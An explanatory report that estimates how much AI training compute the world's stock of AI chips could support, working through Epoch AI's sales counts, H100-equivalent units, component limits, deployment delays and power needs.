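# Estimating how much AI capability existing chips and computing power could support

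## The question and the quantities it rests on

AI chips are processors built for the parallel arithmetic that artificial-intelligence models need. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware and models, reports in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that sellers had delivered computing power equal to about 20 million Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025. The H100 was the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Building one of the most capable models takes tens to hundreds of thousands of chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), and most training runs with a published chip count are at the low end of that range. Even 200,000 H100s would be one percent of the total delivered. How capable an AI system could existing hardware support if somebody put as much of it as possible to that use?

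Answering takes a chain of estimates, and the chain needs a handful of units.

### The units

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. The size of a training run is the number of FLOP it used. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judge in the *International AI Safety Report* that the largest runs have likely passed 10²⁶ FLOP. FLOP/s measures a chip's speed, in operations per second. An H100 chip peaks at 1,979 trillion FLOP/s on 8-bit numbers. The common spelling "FLOPS" can mean either FLOP or FLOP/s.

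Even the 1,979 figure is easy to misread. NVIDIA's H100 datasheet lists 3,958 trillion for 8-bit arithmetic, with an asterisk. Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100* explains that the asterisk means "with sparsity", a feature that doubles the chip's speed on models with a suitable pattern of zeros. Without it, the 8-bit speed is 1,979 trillion. The H100 also works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, according to NVIDIA (2022), so 1,979 appears in the datasheet's 16-bit rows too, as the speed with sparsity. Anyone who takes it for the chip's ordinary 16-bit speed overestimates that speed by a factor of two.

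Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them to H100-equivalents (H100e), a measure of computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak 8-bit speed, without sparsity, by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them make 2.3 million H100e. The H100e total for the end of 2025 is easy to confuse with the number of physical chips shipped by then, because Epoch AI happens to estimate both at roughly 20 million.

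Training is the process that adjusts a model's internal numbers until it performs well. Inference is running the trained model to produce answers or carry out tasks. The same chips can often do both. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used about half of its computing power in 2025 for inference and about half for research and development, which includes training, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

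No chip sustains its peak speed throughout a training run, because it has to wait for data from memory and from other chips. Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak operations per second that does useful work. At an assumed 40% utilisation, an H100 delivers about 790 trillion useful FLOP/s, or about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP in 100 days. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy about 15,000 H100s for 100 days.

Other writers use "utilisation" differently. The demand-side part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* infers China's computing power from the work its AI industry has to do. There, "utilisation" means the share of the whole fleet operating at a given moment, which it puts at 20%. A chip can operate all day and still do useful work at 40% of its peak.

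IT power is the peak electricity drawn by the computing equipment, excluding cooling and losses in the building. One H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, the server around it draws more, and the whole building draws more still. Business Today's *Hidden AI cost*, citing Stanford University's AI Index 2026, puts AI data centres worldwide at 29.6 gigawatts in late 2025 and the chips inside them at 11.8. IT power lies between those two figures. Press releases about "a one-gigawatt site" often don't specify whether the gigawatt covers the chips, all the computing equipment or the whole building. A reader who assumes it is all chip power could overstate the amount of hardware by a factor of about two and a half.

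### The chain of estimation

The estimate runs from chips sold to chips running, then to the chips one developer controls, the compute in one run, and finally capability. Up to the compute in one run, each step is a multiplication:

C = N × r × s × f × P × u × T

Here C is the compute of the run in FLOP and N is the sold stock in H100e. The share installed and powered is r, the share under one developer's control is s, and the share of that developer's chips used for the run is f. P is the H100's peak speed, u is utilisation and T is the length of the run in seconds.

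| Quantity | Multiply the line above by | Example value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold stock | – | – | 20 million H100e |
| Operating stock | share installed and powered | 0.8 | 16 million H100e |
| One developer's chips | that developer's share | 0.11 | 1.76 million H100e |
| Chips in one run | share given to the run | 0.5 | 0.88 million H100e |
| Compute in one run | peak speed × utilisation × duration | 1,979 trillion FLOP/s × 0.4 × 100 days | about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

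The 0.8 follows from one of Epoch AI's assumptions about how long installation takes, and the 0.11 is close to OpenAI's share at the end of 2025. The last three choices (half the chips, 40%, 100 days) are illustrative round numbers. Together, these values give a run about 60 times as large as a 10²⁶ run.

Even the number of chips is an estimate. Nvidia does not consistently report sales by chip type, so Epoch AI divides the company's revenue among chip types and uses their prices to infer the number of chips. In this chain of estimates, a developer "controls" the chips it uses, even if it does not own them. Epoch AI points out that most frontier developers rent the chips they train on.

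The estimate multiplies these quantities together, so their errors multiply too. Epoch AI's intervals for chip sales mostly extend a factor of about 1.5 either side of the central figure. If the developer's share, the share given to the run and the utilisation are each as uncertain as that, four errors of that size in the same direction would put the answer off by a factor of 1.5⁴, or about five. Independent errors would partly cancel, giving a combined error of a factor of about 2.25 either way (the squares of the errors' logarithms add).

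Dividing by a poorly known share makes an estimate even less reliable. ChinaTalk estimates from demand that 558,000 H100e are in use, then divides by 20%, its estimate of the share of the fleet in operation, to get a total of 2.8 million. It allows for a share between 10% and 30%, which gives totals from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million. ChinaTalk says each percentage point changes the total by roughly 186,000 H100e, but that is the average over the whole range. One point changes the total by about 140,000 near 20% and about 500,000 near 10%.

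The links are also not always independent. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's chips from the 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity that OpenAI disclosed, which it converted to about 1.7 million H100e, rather than by multiplying down from world sales. Dividing that figure by the operating stock gives OpenAI's share, which is 11% if 16 million H100e were running and 14% if 12 million were. Multiplying either share by the stock used to calculate it gives 1.7 million again, so uncertainty about how many chips were installed doesn't affect the result. Multiplying 14% by 16 million instead gives about 2.2 million, which is roughly a third too high.

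Estimates are therefore better when they start as far down the chain as disclosures allow. For SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), whose main data centres are well documented, the top of Epoch AI's 90% interval is 1.3 times the bottom. For Google DeepMind, where the estimate depends on how Google splits its chips among cloud customers, its own products and its AI laboratory, the ratio is 2.5.

Bengio and colleagues summarise evidence that each tenfold increase in training compute tends to improve performance by a predictable amount. An error of a factor of two in the compute estimate therefore shifts the performance forecast by only about a third of the gain from a tenfold increase. But this pattern is empirical and may fail at scales nobody has tried, and researchers cannot reliably predict when a particular ability will appear.

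### Three shortfalls under one word

People call the world's AI hardware "underused", and the word covers three situations with different causes and different remedies.

Some chips are not running. If chips start running one quarter after they are sold, about 16 million of the 20 million H100e were in operation at the end of 2025, and if the delay is two quarters, about 12 million were. The rest were in transit, awaiting installation, or in a warehouse for lack of electricity, so an AI company could not bring them into use by changing its training plans.

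A larger amount of hardware runs all day on work other than the biggest training run, such as answering users' questions, ranking posts and advertisements, serving cloud customers or running experiments. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Epoch AI earlier estimated that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. It also notes that a laboratory with a million H100e could carry out dozens of runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at the same time. A developer could move some of these chips to one giant run without building anything, but because they are already in use, it would lose revenue and have to abandon experiments.

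The remaining shortfall, which counting chips cannot reveal, is that a trained model can often do more than its users get out of it. Bengio and colleagues describe large gains in mathematics, software and science when a model can spend more computing power on intermediate steps before it answers, and further gains from tools and the software that connects them to the model. None of this requires a larger initial training run, but longer reasoning uses inference compute, so it competes with other uses for the chips already running.

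The confusion seriously distorts estimates. Most of the chips outside a given run are doing other work, so comparing 15,000 chips in a run with 20 million sold wrongly suggests that 99.9% of the hardware is idle. ChinaTalk's 20% figure mixes categories less severely, since the other 80% includes chips in reserve, in transit, between runs and not yet fully online.

### In what sense the result is an upper bound

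The compute ceiling is the largest amount of training or inference compute that a given stock of hardware could deliver under stated assumptions. It means very little without those assumptions. If the estimated 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025 all ran at peak speed for a year, they would deliver about 10³⁰ FLOP. Nobody could train a model with this physical maximum, because the chips belong to rival companies in many countries, their designs do not work together easily, and the largest single site in June 2025 held about 300,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI.

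A plausible maximum counts only the chips one developer could realistically bring together, running at a utilisation that engineers achieve, for a sensible length of time. The table's example of 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP is a generous estimate of this maximum because it assumes that half of a leading developer's chips go to a single job. It is still about 170 times smaller than the physical maximum, so a quoted ceiling is hard to interpret unless it is clear which of the two is meant.

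Neither figure puts a fixed limit on capability. Bengio and colleagues report that better algorithms have been cutting the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of two to six a year. After two years at those rates, the same chips could do what would now take 4 to 36 times as many. OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than its predecessor GPT-4.5, and it scores higher on a range of tests. A ceiling on capability therefore applies only to the algorithms of a stated date and to a stated period. The period matters because a run twice as long does twice as much computation and the stock keeps growing (it roughly tripled in 2025).

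The kind of work also matters, because H100e measures arithmetic speed, while inference depends heavily on memory and communication between chips. By an index that accounts for these, capacity to run AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6 times in a year across all chips sold, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Peak arithmetic speed grew 2.6 times, so an H100e count would have missed much of the growth. But when Epoch AI checked the index on a real model, Kimi K3, Nvidia's GB300 chips reached only about half the predicted throughput, as the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026).

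The true stock may be higher than 20 million, because that figure is a central estimate and Epoch AI counts only chips from the five largest designers. If it is, a "maximum" computed from 20 million is too low.

### Why people want the number

Forecasters can use the ceiling to estimate how long the leading developers can keep expanding faster than chip production. In a deliberately naive example from Epoch AI, two companies together hold 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their chips each year while the world's stock triples. Their share doubles after two and a half years and reaches about 80% after five. After that, their growth has to follow chip production.

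The same arithmetic applies to proposals to pause AI training. If developers stopped large runs for a year while deliveries continued and the stock tripled again, the largest feasible run would be about three times as large at the end of the pause as at the start, not counting gains from better algorithms. A pause that also stopped chip purchases would not have this effect. The accumulated chips could create a hardware overhang, meaning that hardware already available would allow a rapid gain in capability once some other obstacle is gone.

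Governments want to compare countries' AI compute, above all that of the United States and China, since Washington restricts the sale of advanced chips to China and needs to know how well the restrictions work. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. ChinaTalk estimated China's supply by adding up legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and chips rented abroad. The total was about 2.8 million H100e, almost exactly the same as its independent demand-side estimate. ChinaTalk is confident in the supply-side figure only to within an order of magnitude, and the analyst behind the demand-side estimate concedes that the two could both be wrong in ways that happen to cancel.

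## Counting the chips that have been sold

Epoch AI works out its figure of 20 million H100e mostly from company accounts and chip prices. Nvidia's accounts matter most, because Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the total computing power.

### Nvidia: revenue divided by price

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales data starts from the revenue of Nvidia's data-centre division, which excludes gaming cards and chips for cars. Nvidia splits that revenue into networking equipment and "compute". Epoch AI uses the compute part and assumes that 95–99% of it comes from hardware and the rest from software and cloud services. It then divides each quarter's hardware revenue among the chip models, based mostly on what Nvidia's executives say when presenting quarterly results. Dividing each model's revenue by its average price gives the number of chips sold.

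For example, Nvidia's compute revenue was $102.3 billion in its financial year from February 2024 to January 2025. If 97% of that came from hardware, hardware revenue was $99.2 billion. Blackwell, the chip generation that Nvidia launched in late 2024, brought in $11 billion in the last quarter. The H20, a much slower chip that Nvidia designed to comply with US limits on exports to China, made up about 13% of hardware revenue, or $12.9 billion. The other $75.3 billion came from the H100 and the H200, a later version with more memory. Epoch AI counts these two Hopper-generation chips together because Nvidia doesn't report them separately.

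| Chip | Revenue | Average price | Chips | H100e per chip | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | $75.3 billion | $28,200 | 2.67 million | 1 | 2.67 million |
| H20 | $12.9 billion | $12,200 | 1.06 million | 0.15 | 0.16 million |
| Blackwell | $11.0 billion | $37,200 | 0.30 million | 2.5 | 0.74 million |
| Total | $99.2 billion | – | 4.03 million | – | 3.57 million |

The prices are the midpoints (geometric means) of Epoch AI's ranges. The 2.5 for Blackwell comes from multiplying two other figures. Epoch AI calculates that in late 2025 the B200, the first widely sold Blackwell chip, gave about 1.76 times as much computing power per dollar as an H100, and it cost about 1.45 times as much.

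Epoch AI estimates sales by quarter. Its figures for calendar 2024 also add up to 2.67 million H100s and H200s, and 0.96 million H20s. They include only 201,000 Blackwell chips, because the last quarter of Nvidia's financial year ran into January 2025. Epoch AI assumes that chips sell at a constant rate within each quarter, so it counts about a third of that quarter's Blackwell sales in 2025.

Price is a large source of uncertainty. Epoch AI assumes that an H100 or H200 cost $25,000 to $32,000 in 2024, so $75.3 billion would buy between 2.35 million and 3.0 million chips. Outside reports vary even more. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, put the H100 at $20,000–23,000 in September 2024, while CNBC had reported analysts' estimates of $25,000–40,000 that March. Part of the spread arises because Nvidia sells some chips inside complete servers, whose other parts can also count as compute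 revenue. One cost breakdown of an eight-chip H100 server puts its price 38% above that of the chips alone. But most buyers seem to get their servers from other companies, such as Dell, so Epoch AI makes only a small adjustment for this.

### The check against Nvidia's own numbers

In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 6 million Blackwell "GPUs" through October of that year, excluding China. A GPU (graphics processing unit) is the kind of processor Nvidia sells for AI, and the term normally means one packaged chip. But a Blackwell package contains two pieces of silicon, called dies, and Huang counted each die as a GPU. The small print on his slide reads "Blackwell and Rubin are 2 GPUs per chip". The 6 million "GPUs" are therefore 3 million packages. Counting them as 6 million packages would add 3 million chips that don't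 exist, or about 7.5 million H100e, which is more than a third of the world total.

Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hopper and 2.54 million Blackwell chips for the same period. Its total is only 2% below Nvidia's because the overcount of Hopper chips nearly offsets the undercount of Blackwell chips. Its estimate of computing power is about 7% too low, since each missing Blackwell chip counts for 2.5 H100e.

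The model's 2.54 million Blackwell packages contain 5.1 million dies, well short of 6 million. The gap is too large for rounding to explain, and Epoch AI points out that the head of a listed company would more likely round down than up. Epoch AI may have credited too much of the 2025 revenue to Hopper instead of Blackwell, although Nvidia's comments on the split were fairly specific. Epoch AI's Blackwell prices may also be too high, and prices about 15% lower would close the gap. It prices every Blackwell chip as if it were part of a GB200 or GB300 system, which is how Nvidia sells most of them. Chips sold outside those systems cost less, and the B100, a weaker variant, costs less still. If these cheaper chips made up a significant share of sales, the missing chips are mostly slower ones and the shortfall in computing power is smaller than 7%.

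The good match for Hopper is weaker evidence than it looks. In January 2026, according to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI fixed a programming error that had made its 2024 and 2025 prices higher than intended. The corrected model gave more H100s and H200s than Nvidia had apparently shipped, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions, and the total ended up almost where it had been. Nvidia's disclosure therefore helped set the Hopper estimate and can't also confirm it. The revenue figures don't match well. Huang put Hopper sales at $100 billion, or $25,000 a chip, while Epoch AI's split of Nvidia's revenue gives $126 billion.

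### Makers that disclose less

Google doesn't publish sales figures for its AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs). It buys them from Broadcom, which helps design them and arranges their manufacture, so Epoch AI starts from Broadcom's accounts. Broadcom's revenue from AI semiconductors was about $20 billion in its 2025 financial year. About 65% of that, or $13 billion, came from custom processors, and Epoch AI attributes roughly $12 billion to Google. To estimate the price of each chip, it adds up the cost of the silicon, memory, packaging and other parts, then allows for Broadcom's profit margin, which it estimates at around 60%. At that margin the production cost is 40% of the price, so a TPUv7 that costs about $5,000 to make sells for roughly $12,000.

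Estimates of Google's computing power depend far more on the mix of chip models than on total spending. A billion dollars buys about 370,000 of the older TPUv5e, with the computing power of 74,000 H100s, or 244,000 of the newer TPUv6e, with the computing power of 226,000 H100s. When Epoch AI revised its assumptions in January 2026, mainly to allow for Google switching to new models faster, its estimate of the number of TPUs rose by 5% and its estimate of their computing power by 36%.

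Broadcom's other customers are now making the method harder to apply. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that the company has started shipping OpenAI's first chip. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* adds that chips for Meta and TPUs for the AI company Anthropic are growing too. Broadcom expects $21.7 billion of AI semiconductor revenue in a single quarter, more than in all of 2025, so a wrong guess about Google's share now produces a much larger error.

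Amazon stated in February 2026 that 1.4 million of its Trainium2 chips had "landed", which could mean delivered or already running. Epoch AI adopted that number, equivalent to about 0.9 million H100e, as its estimate for the end of 2025. Its previous estimate was 2.5 million chips, based on satellite images of Amazon's data centres and guesses about what share of the chips they held. That was 1.8 times too high, a larger error than most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals allow for, which is a reason not to trust those intervals where the evidence is indirect. Epoch AI did say that it trusted its Trainium estimate least.

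AMD, Nvidia's closest direct competitor, reports revenue from AI chips and ordinary server processors together. Epoch AI starts from AMD's statement that its AI chips brought in over $5 billion in 2024 and estimates the chips' share of revenue in later quarters.

Epoch AI has no revenue model for Huawei, the largest Chinese maker, and instead combines other analysts' counts. Those counts differ widely for 2025. SemiAnalysis projected 152,000 of the older Ascend 910B and 653,000 of the faster 910C, while the brokerage Bernstein projected 350,000 of each and the US Commerce Department projected only 200,000 Ascends in total. Epoch AI relies mostly on SemiAnalysis because its work is more detailed, and estimates 530,000 H100e for the year, with a 90% range of 450,000 to 620,000. Bernstein's counts convert to about 390,000 H100e, which is below that range, so the range looks too narrow.

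The annual report of Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, is much more informative. It lists 117,436 chips sold in 2025 across all product lines. Some were small chips for devices outside data centres, which sold for about 471 yuan each in 2024. At that price, the 3.39 million yuan Cambricon earned from them in 2025 would mean it sold about 7,200. That leaves about 110,000 Siyuan 590s, Cambricon's main AI chip. Each is equivalent to about 0.26 H100e, which gives a total of roughly 29,000 H100e.

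Together, the two Chinese makers sold about 0.75 million H100e in 2024 and 2025, less than 4% of the world total. Huawei built some of its chips with foreign silicon and memory, which tighter US export controls have since restricted.

### How many chips the components allow

An AI processor starts as a pattern of circuits on a silicon wafer, called a logic wafer. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC uses an advanced packaging process called CoWoS to join the processor to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips that sit beside it. The supply of logic wafers, HBM and CoWoS packaging limits how many chips designers can sell, even if the revenue method gives a higher number.

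Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its component data converts chips into the memory they need:

memory needed ($) = chips × gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte ÷ packaging yield

The packaging yield is the share of packages that work, and a failed package wastes its memory. A B300, the later Blackwell model, carries 288 gigabytes. At $15 a gigabyte and an assumed yield of 95%, a million B300s need $4.5 billion of memory, or 13% of the $35 billion HBM market in 2025. The number of packaging wafers needed is the number of chips divided by the number of packages that fit on a wafer and by the packaging yield. The calculation for logic wafers is similar, but also accounts for faulty dies.

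By this calculation, Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD used about 90% of the world's HBM in 2025 and 87% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity, but only about 10% of its advanced logic wafers. Memory and packaging therefore limited production, rather than logic wafers. If Epoch AI has the size of the memory market and the memory in each chip right, the four companies can't have made more than about 11% more chips than it estimates, because there was no memory for them. This check can't detect an overcount, which would only make the calculation assign too little memory to everyone else.

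The component in shortest supply has changed over time. The four designers used 98–99% of CoWoS capacity in the winter of 2024–25, but their share fell to about 85% after TSMC expanded. Their share of HBM rose from around two thirds in 2024 to 97% in the last quarter of 2025, partly because a B300 carries 3.6 times as much memory as an H100. The 97% figure depends on how Epoch AI interprets Nvidia's inventories, and Epoch AI has more confidence in the annual figures.

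Outside estimates mostly agree with Epoch AI's. The bank JP Morgan estimated Nvidia's packaging demand in 2024 at 192,000 wafers, while Epoch AI estimated 187,000. JP Morgan's 2025 estimate for Broadcom is 96,000 wafers, well above Epoch AI's 81,000 for Google, perhaps because it includes chips for Broadcom's other customers.

Components also go into chips that nobody has bought yet. Designers use logic wafers about ten weeks before they sell the finished chip, and memory and packaging capacity about eight weeks before. Export rules can delay a sale for much longer or prevent it. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia wrote off 600,000–700,000 H20s after the United States restricted them in April 2025, and Reuters reported that Nvidia held about 700,000 H200s at the end of the year. Together, these unsold chips amounted to about 0.8 million H100e, nearly all of it in the H200s.

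### The world total and how fast it grows

Epoch AI's first worldwide count, published in January 2026 in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, was more than 15 million H100e. The Nvidia data in that count ended in October 2025. The later figure of about 20 million covers sales to the end of 2025.

Epoch AI's two published growth rates for the H100e sold in each quarter differ because they cover different periods. In January, Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* reported growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022, and *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) gives a 90% range of 2.7 to 4.1 times. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported 2.5 times a year since 2024, a doubling every nine months. The newer rate leaves out 2023, when quarterly sales grew about sixfold after the release of ChatGPT. It is the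 better starting point for a forecast, because a surge from such a small base is unlikely to recur. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Rubin, the next generation of Nvidia chips, which had no recorded sales by July 2026.

Extrapolating the trend puts the total sold by the end of 2026 at roughly 45 to 53 million H100e. Epoch AI estimates 2025 sales at more than 10 million, and if the stock of sold chips tripled that year, sales were about 13 million. Growth of 2.5 times implies sales of 25 to 33 million in 2026. Sales data for 2026 are consistent with this growth. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter alone, whereas all the makers in Epoch AI's data together sold about 1.4 million in the third quarter of 2024.

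Packaging could slow this growth. Analysts expect CoWoS capacity to rise from about 70,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to about 100,000 at the end of 2026. With steady expansion, average capacity in 2026 would be about 1.6 times that of 2025. For total computing power to grow 2.5 times, each wafer would therefore have to carry about 1.6 times as much, unless designers take up spare capacity. Newer chips provide some of this increase. Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 rose 65% in number and 100% in computing power.

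Press reports often confuse the number of chips with the number of H100 equivalents (H100e). In August 2026 Satariano, Mozur and colleagues wrote in *The New York Times* that data centres held about 20 million AI chips, a number set to double every nine months and reach 200 million by the end of 2028. Later in the article they give the 200 million in H100e, so the 20 million is evidently in H100e too. The mistake makes no difference for the end of 2025, when the two counts happened to be equal, but it makes a large one for 2028. If the chips added after 2025 average 2.5 H100e each, as the TPUs of late 2026 do, 200 million H100e will be only about 92 million chips.

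The date is also misleading, because Satariano and colleagues present 20 million as the August 2026 figure, but it matches Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025. If the stock kept doubling every nine months, buyers would have had more than 30 million H100e by August. Starting from the end of 2025, the stock would reach 200 million by the end of 2028 even if it doubled only every 11 months.

### What the count leaves out

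Epoch AI counts chips when sellers deliver them, before they are installed, and doesn't subtract chips that owners have retired. AI chips probably last three to six years, so some from 2022 may already be out of service. Counting retired chips has little effect on the total because sales have grown so fast. The chips sold in 2022 and 2023 in Epoch AI's data add up to about 1.6 million H100e, so removing all of them would lower the total by 8%.

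The data cover six chip designers. Epoch AI believes all other designers' chips together account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power, though it admits its research on most of them was shallow. If the missing share were 10%, including it would raise the total from 20 million to about 22 million H100e. The omitted designers include Microsoft, Intel, younger companies such as Cerebras and Groq, and Meta, which has installed "hundreds of thousands" of its own chips, most of them probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's speed. The count also excludes gaming cards, which can run small models.

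A more serious weakness is that the unit ignores memory, networks and software. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and an H100 has 80, but each counts as one H100e. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, where arithmetic speed is usually the limit. Some of the speeds are also guesses. For example, Huawei has published no 8-bit rating for the 910C, so Epoch AI assumes it is twice the 16-bit rating.

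Sales figures also don't show where a chip ended up. Smuggling doesn't change the world total, since the seller recorded the sale, but it distorts national totals. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. That would be roughly 90,000 chips if they were all in H100 servers, which usually sell for about $35,000 per chip. Satariano and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that Chinese companies had 1.16 million H100e at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and computing power abroad. ChinaTalk's estimate, which includes both, is 2.8 million.

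## From chips sold to chips running

Analysts disagree about how many of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were running. Epoch AI's estimates range from 12 to 16 million. The technology writer Ed Zitron argues in *Where're All The AI Chips?* (2026) that Nvidia's customers take years to install what they buy. According to Xataka's *Tras gastar cientos de miles de millones de dólares en tarjetas*, he calculates that about half of the AI chips and equipment Nvidia and Broadcom have sold since the start of 2023 are uninstalled or have no power.

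### Converting chips into electricity

The electricity a data centre needs at its peak is:

building power = chips × rated power × server overhead × IT overhead × facility overhead

Rated power is the most a chip should draw at full load. The server overhead adds the power used by the ordinary processors, memory and fans around the chip, and the IT overhead adds the power used by networking and other computing equipment outside the server. The facility overhead, usually called power usage effectiveness (PUE), adds cooling and electrical losses. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives figures for the server and IT overheads and puts PUE between 1.1 and 1.7, and the table uses 1.35.

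| Power per chip | H100 | GB200 |
|---|---|---|
| Rated power | 700 W | 1,200 W |
| With its share of the server | 1,275 W | 1,833 W |
| With other IT equipment (× 1.14) | 1,453 W | 2,090 W |
| With cooling and losses (× 1.35) | 1,962 W | 2,822 W |
| The same, per H100e | 1,962 W | 1,115 W |

A GB200, the Blackwell chip in Nvidia's 72-chip racks, needs more electricity than an H100 but 43% less for the same computing power.

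Epoch AI estimates the world total by multiplying each chip's rated power by the number sold, then by 2.5 to cover the data centre's other power use. This gives about 30 GW for all chips sold through 2025, close to the peak demand of New York State. Epoch AI based the 2.5 multiplier on a data centre with GB200 servers. The table's figures imply a multiplier of 2.35 for a GB200 and 2.8 for an H100, which would put the world total at 28 or 34 GW respectively. All these totals assume that every chip runs at full power at the same time, so actual consumption is lower.

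Stanford's AI Index gives almost the same total, 29.6 GW, which is also 2.5 times its figure for the chips alone, so the Index probably used Epoch AI's estimate or method. If so, its total is the power the chips sold would need, and isn't independent evidence that this much capacity was running.

The chips not yet running are mostly the newest, which need the least electricity per H100e. If they were all GB200s and amounted to 4 million H100e at the end of 2025, they would have needed about 4.7 GW at Epoch AI's multiplier, and the 16 million H100e already running would have needed about 25 GW. If they amounted to 8 million H100e, they would have needed 9.5 GW, and the 12 million already running would have needed a little over 20 GW.

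Independent figures for running capacity cover only parts of that. OpenAI reported 1.9 GW for the end of 2025 and estimated Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW. Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that about 2 GW of Microsoft's 12 GW was for AI chips. The OpenAI and Microsoft figures overlap because OpenAI rents from Microsoft. The property company CBRE counted about 2.5 GW of newly occupied rented capacity in the main data-centre markets in 2025, which excludes buildings that technology companies own.

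SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Industry Model* tracks over 5,000 data centres through permits, electricity use, public-records requests and satellite images. SemiAnalysis expects 38 GW of IT capacity to come online in the United States in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. That is more than double the 2026 figure, so additions in 2026 must be below 19 GW. If chip makers sell 25 to 33 million H100e in 2026, as the sales trend suggests, and 72% goes to the United States as before, those chips will need 15 to 20 GW of IT power at the GB200's efficiency. American construction could therefore roughly keep pace with chip sales, but the 19 GW is an upper limit on a forecast, and some of that capacity will go to servers without AI chips.

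### Why a short delay leaves so many chips waiting

Deployment lag is the time between the recorded sale of a chip and its first use in a data centre. If every chip waits L years, the chips running today are the ones that sellers had delivered L years ago. In a stock that grows by a factor of G each year:

operating stock = sold stock × G^(−L)

The sold stock roughly tripled in 2025, so G is 3.

| Delay | Share running | Running, out of 20 million H100e |
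|---|---|---|
| Half a quarter | 87% | 17.4 million |
| One quarter | 76% | 15.2 million |
| Two quarters | 58% | 11.5 million |
| One year | 33% | 6.7 million |

Epoch AI's figures for delays of one and two quarters are slightly higher because they come from quarterly sales data rather than an assumption of smooth growth. The share of chips waiting depends as much on the growth rate as on the delay. In a stock growing 10% a year, a one-quarter delay would leave only 2% of the chips waiting.

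The formula gives the wrong answer when some chips wait much longer than others. Suppose three quarters of all chips start work at once and the rest wait a year for electricity. The average delay is three months, for which the table gives 15.2 million H100e running, leaving 4.8 million waiting. The correct figures are 16.7 million running and 3.3 million waiting, because 15 million would have started at once and another 1.7 million (a quarter of the 6.7 million sold more than a year ago) would have finished waiting.

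Measuring the delay only for chips that have just started running causes an error in the opposite direction. In this example, sales tripled over the year, so chips that waited a year make up just a tenth of those starting now. The average delay among all the chips starting now is 1.2 months, which would put the running stock at 17.9 million. That average excludes the 3.3 million chips still in storage, and faster installation wouldn't help them because they lack electricity.

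### What companies have disclosed about the delay

CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, told investors in May 2025 that it took about three months to install new hardware and start earning money from it. By late 2025 it said this happened "within weeks". Epoch AI points out that CoreWeave measures this delay from delivery, whereas Nvidia may record a sale earlier, when it sells to a company that builds servers. A cloud company can also report a short delay because it accepts hardware only when a site is ready. According to Zitron's *where are all the data centers*, CoreWeave added 260 MW of active power in the last quarter of 2025 and 150 MW in the first quarter of 2026, while it had contracts for more than 3 GW.

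In October 2026, Nvidia's Jensen Huang estimated a longer delay of four to five months between the arrival of equipment and its first useful output, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia GTC Berlin Keynote*. With that delay, 13 to 14 million H100e would have been running at the end of 2025. Huang was launching a product that he said would cut the wait to about a month, so he had a reason to emphasise the current delay. But his estimate leaves out any time between the recorded sale and the arrival.

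Technical faults can cause delays even where there is enough power. Early GB200 racks had overheating problems. The later GB300 racks need liquid cooling and up to 142 kilowatts each, so an owner can't simply put them in a hall built for older servers.

The best evidence of long waits comes from Amazon. Business Insider reported in October 2026, citing internal emails, that Amazon's cloud division, AWS, expected about $5 billion of GB300 racks in August and roughly $3 billion a month after that. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Is Buying Billions in AI Chips It Can't Turn On* reports that some of this equipment was in intermediate warehouses because certain AWS sites lacked the power to run it. TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) adds that one AWS team complained it had no clear forecast for installing the racks.

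Amazon replied that keeping finished hardware close to where it will go is "best business practice" and that it has systems to track the equipment. The emails don't show that all the racks were idle, or how long they were idle. Amazon used to take ownership of a finished rack when it reached a data centre, but now does so earlier in the supply chain. Some of the racks in its warehouses might previously have waited just as long with a supplier.

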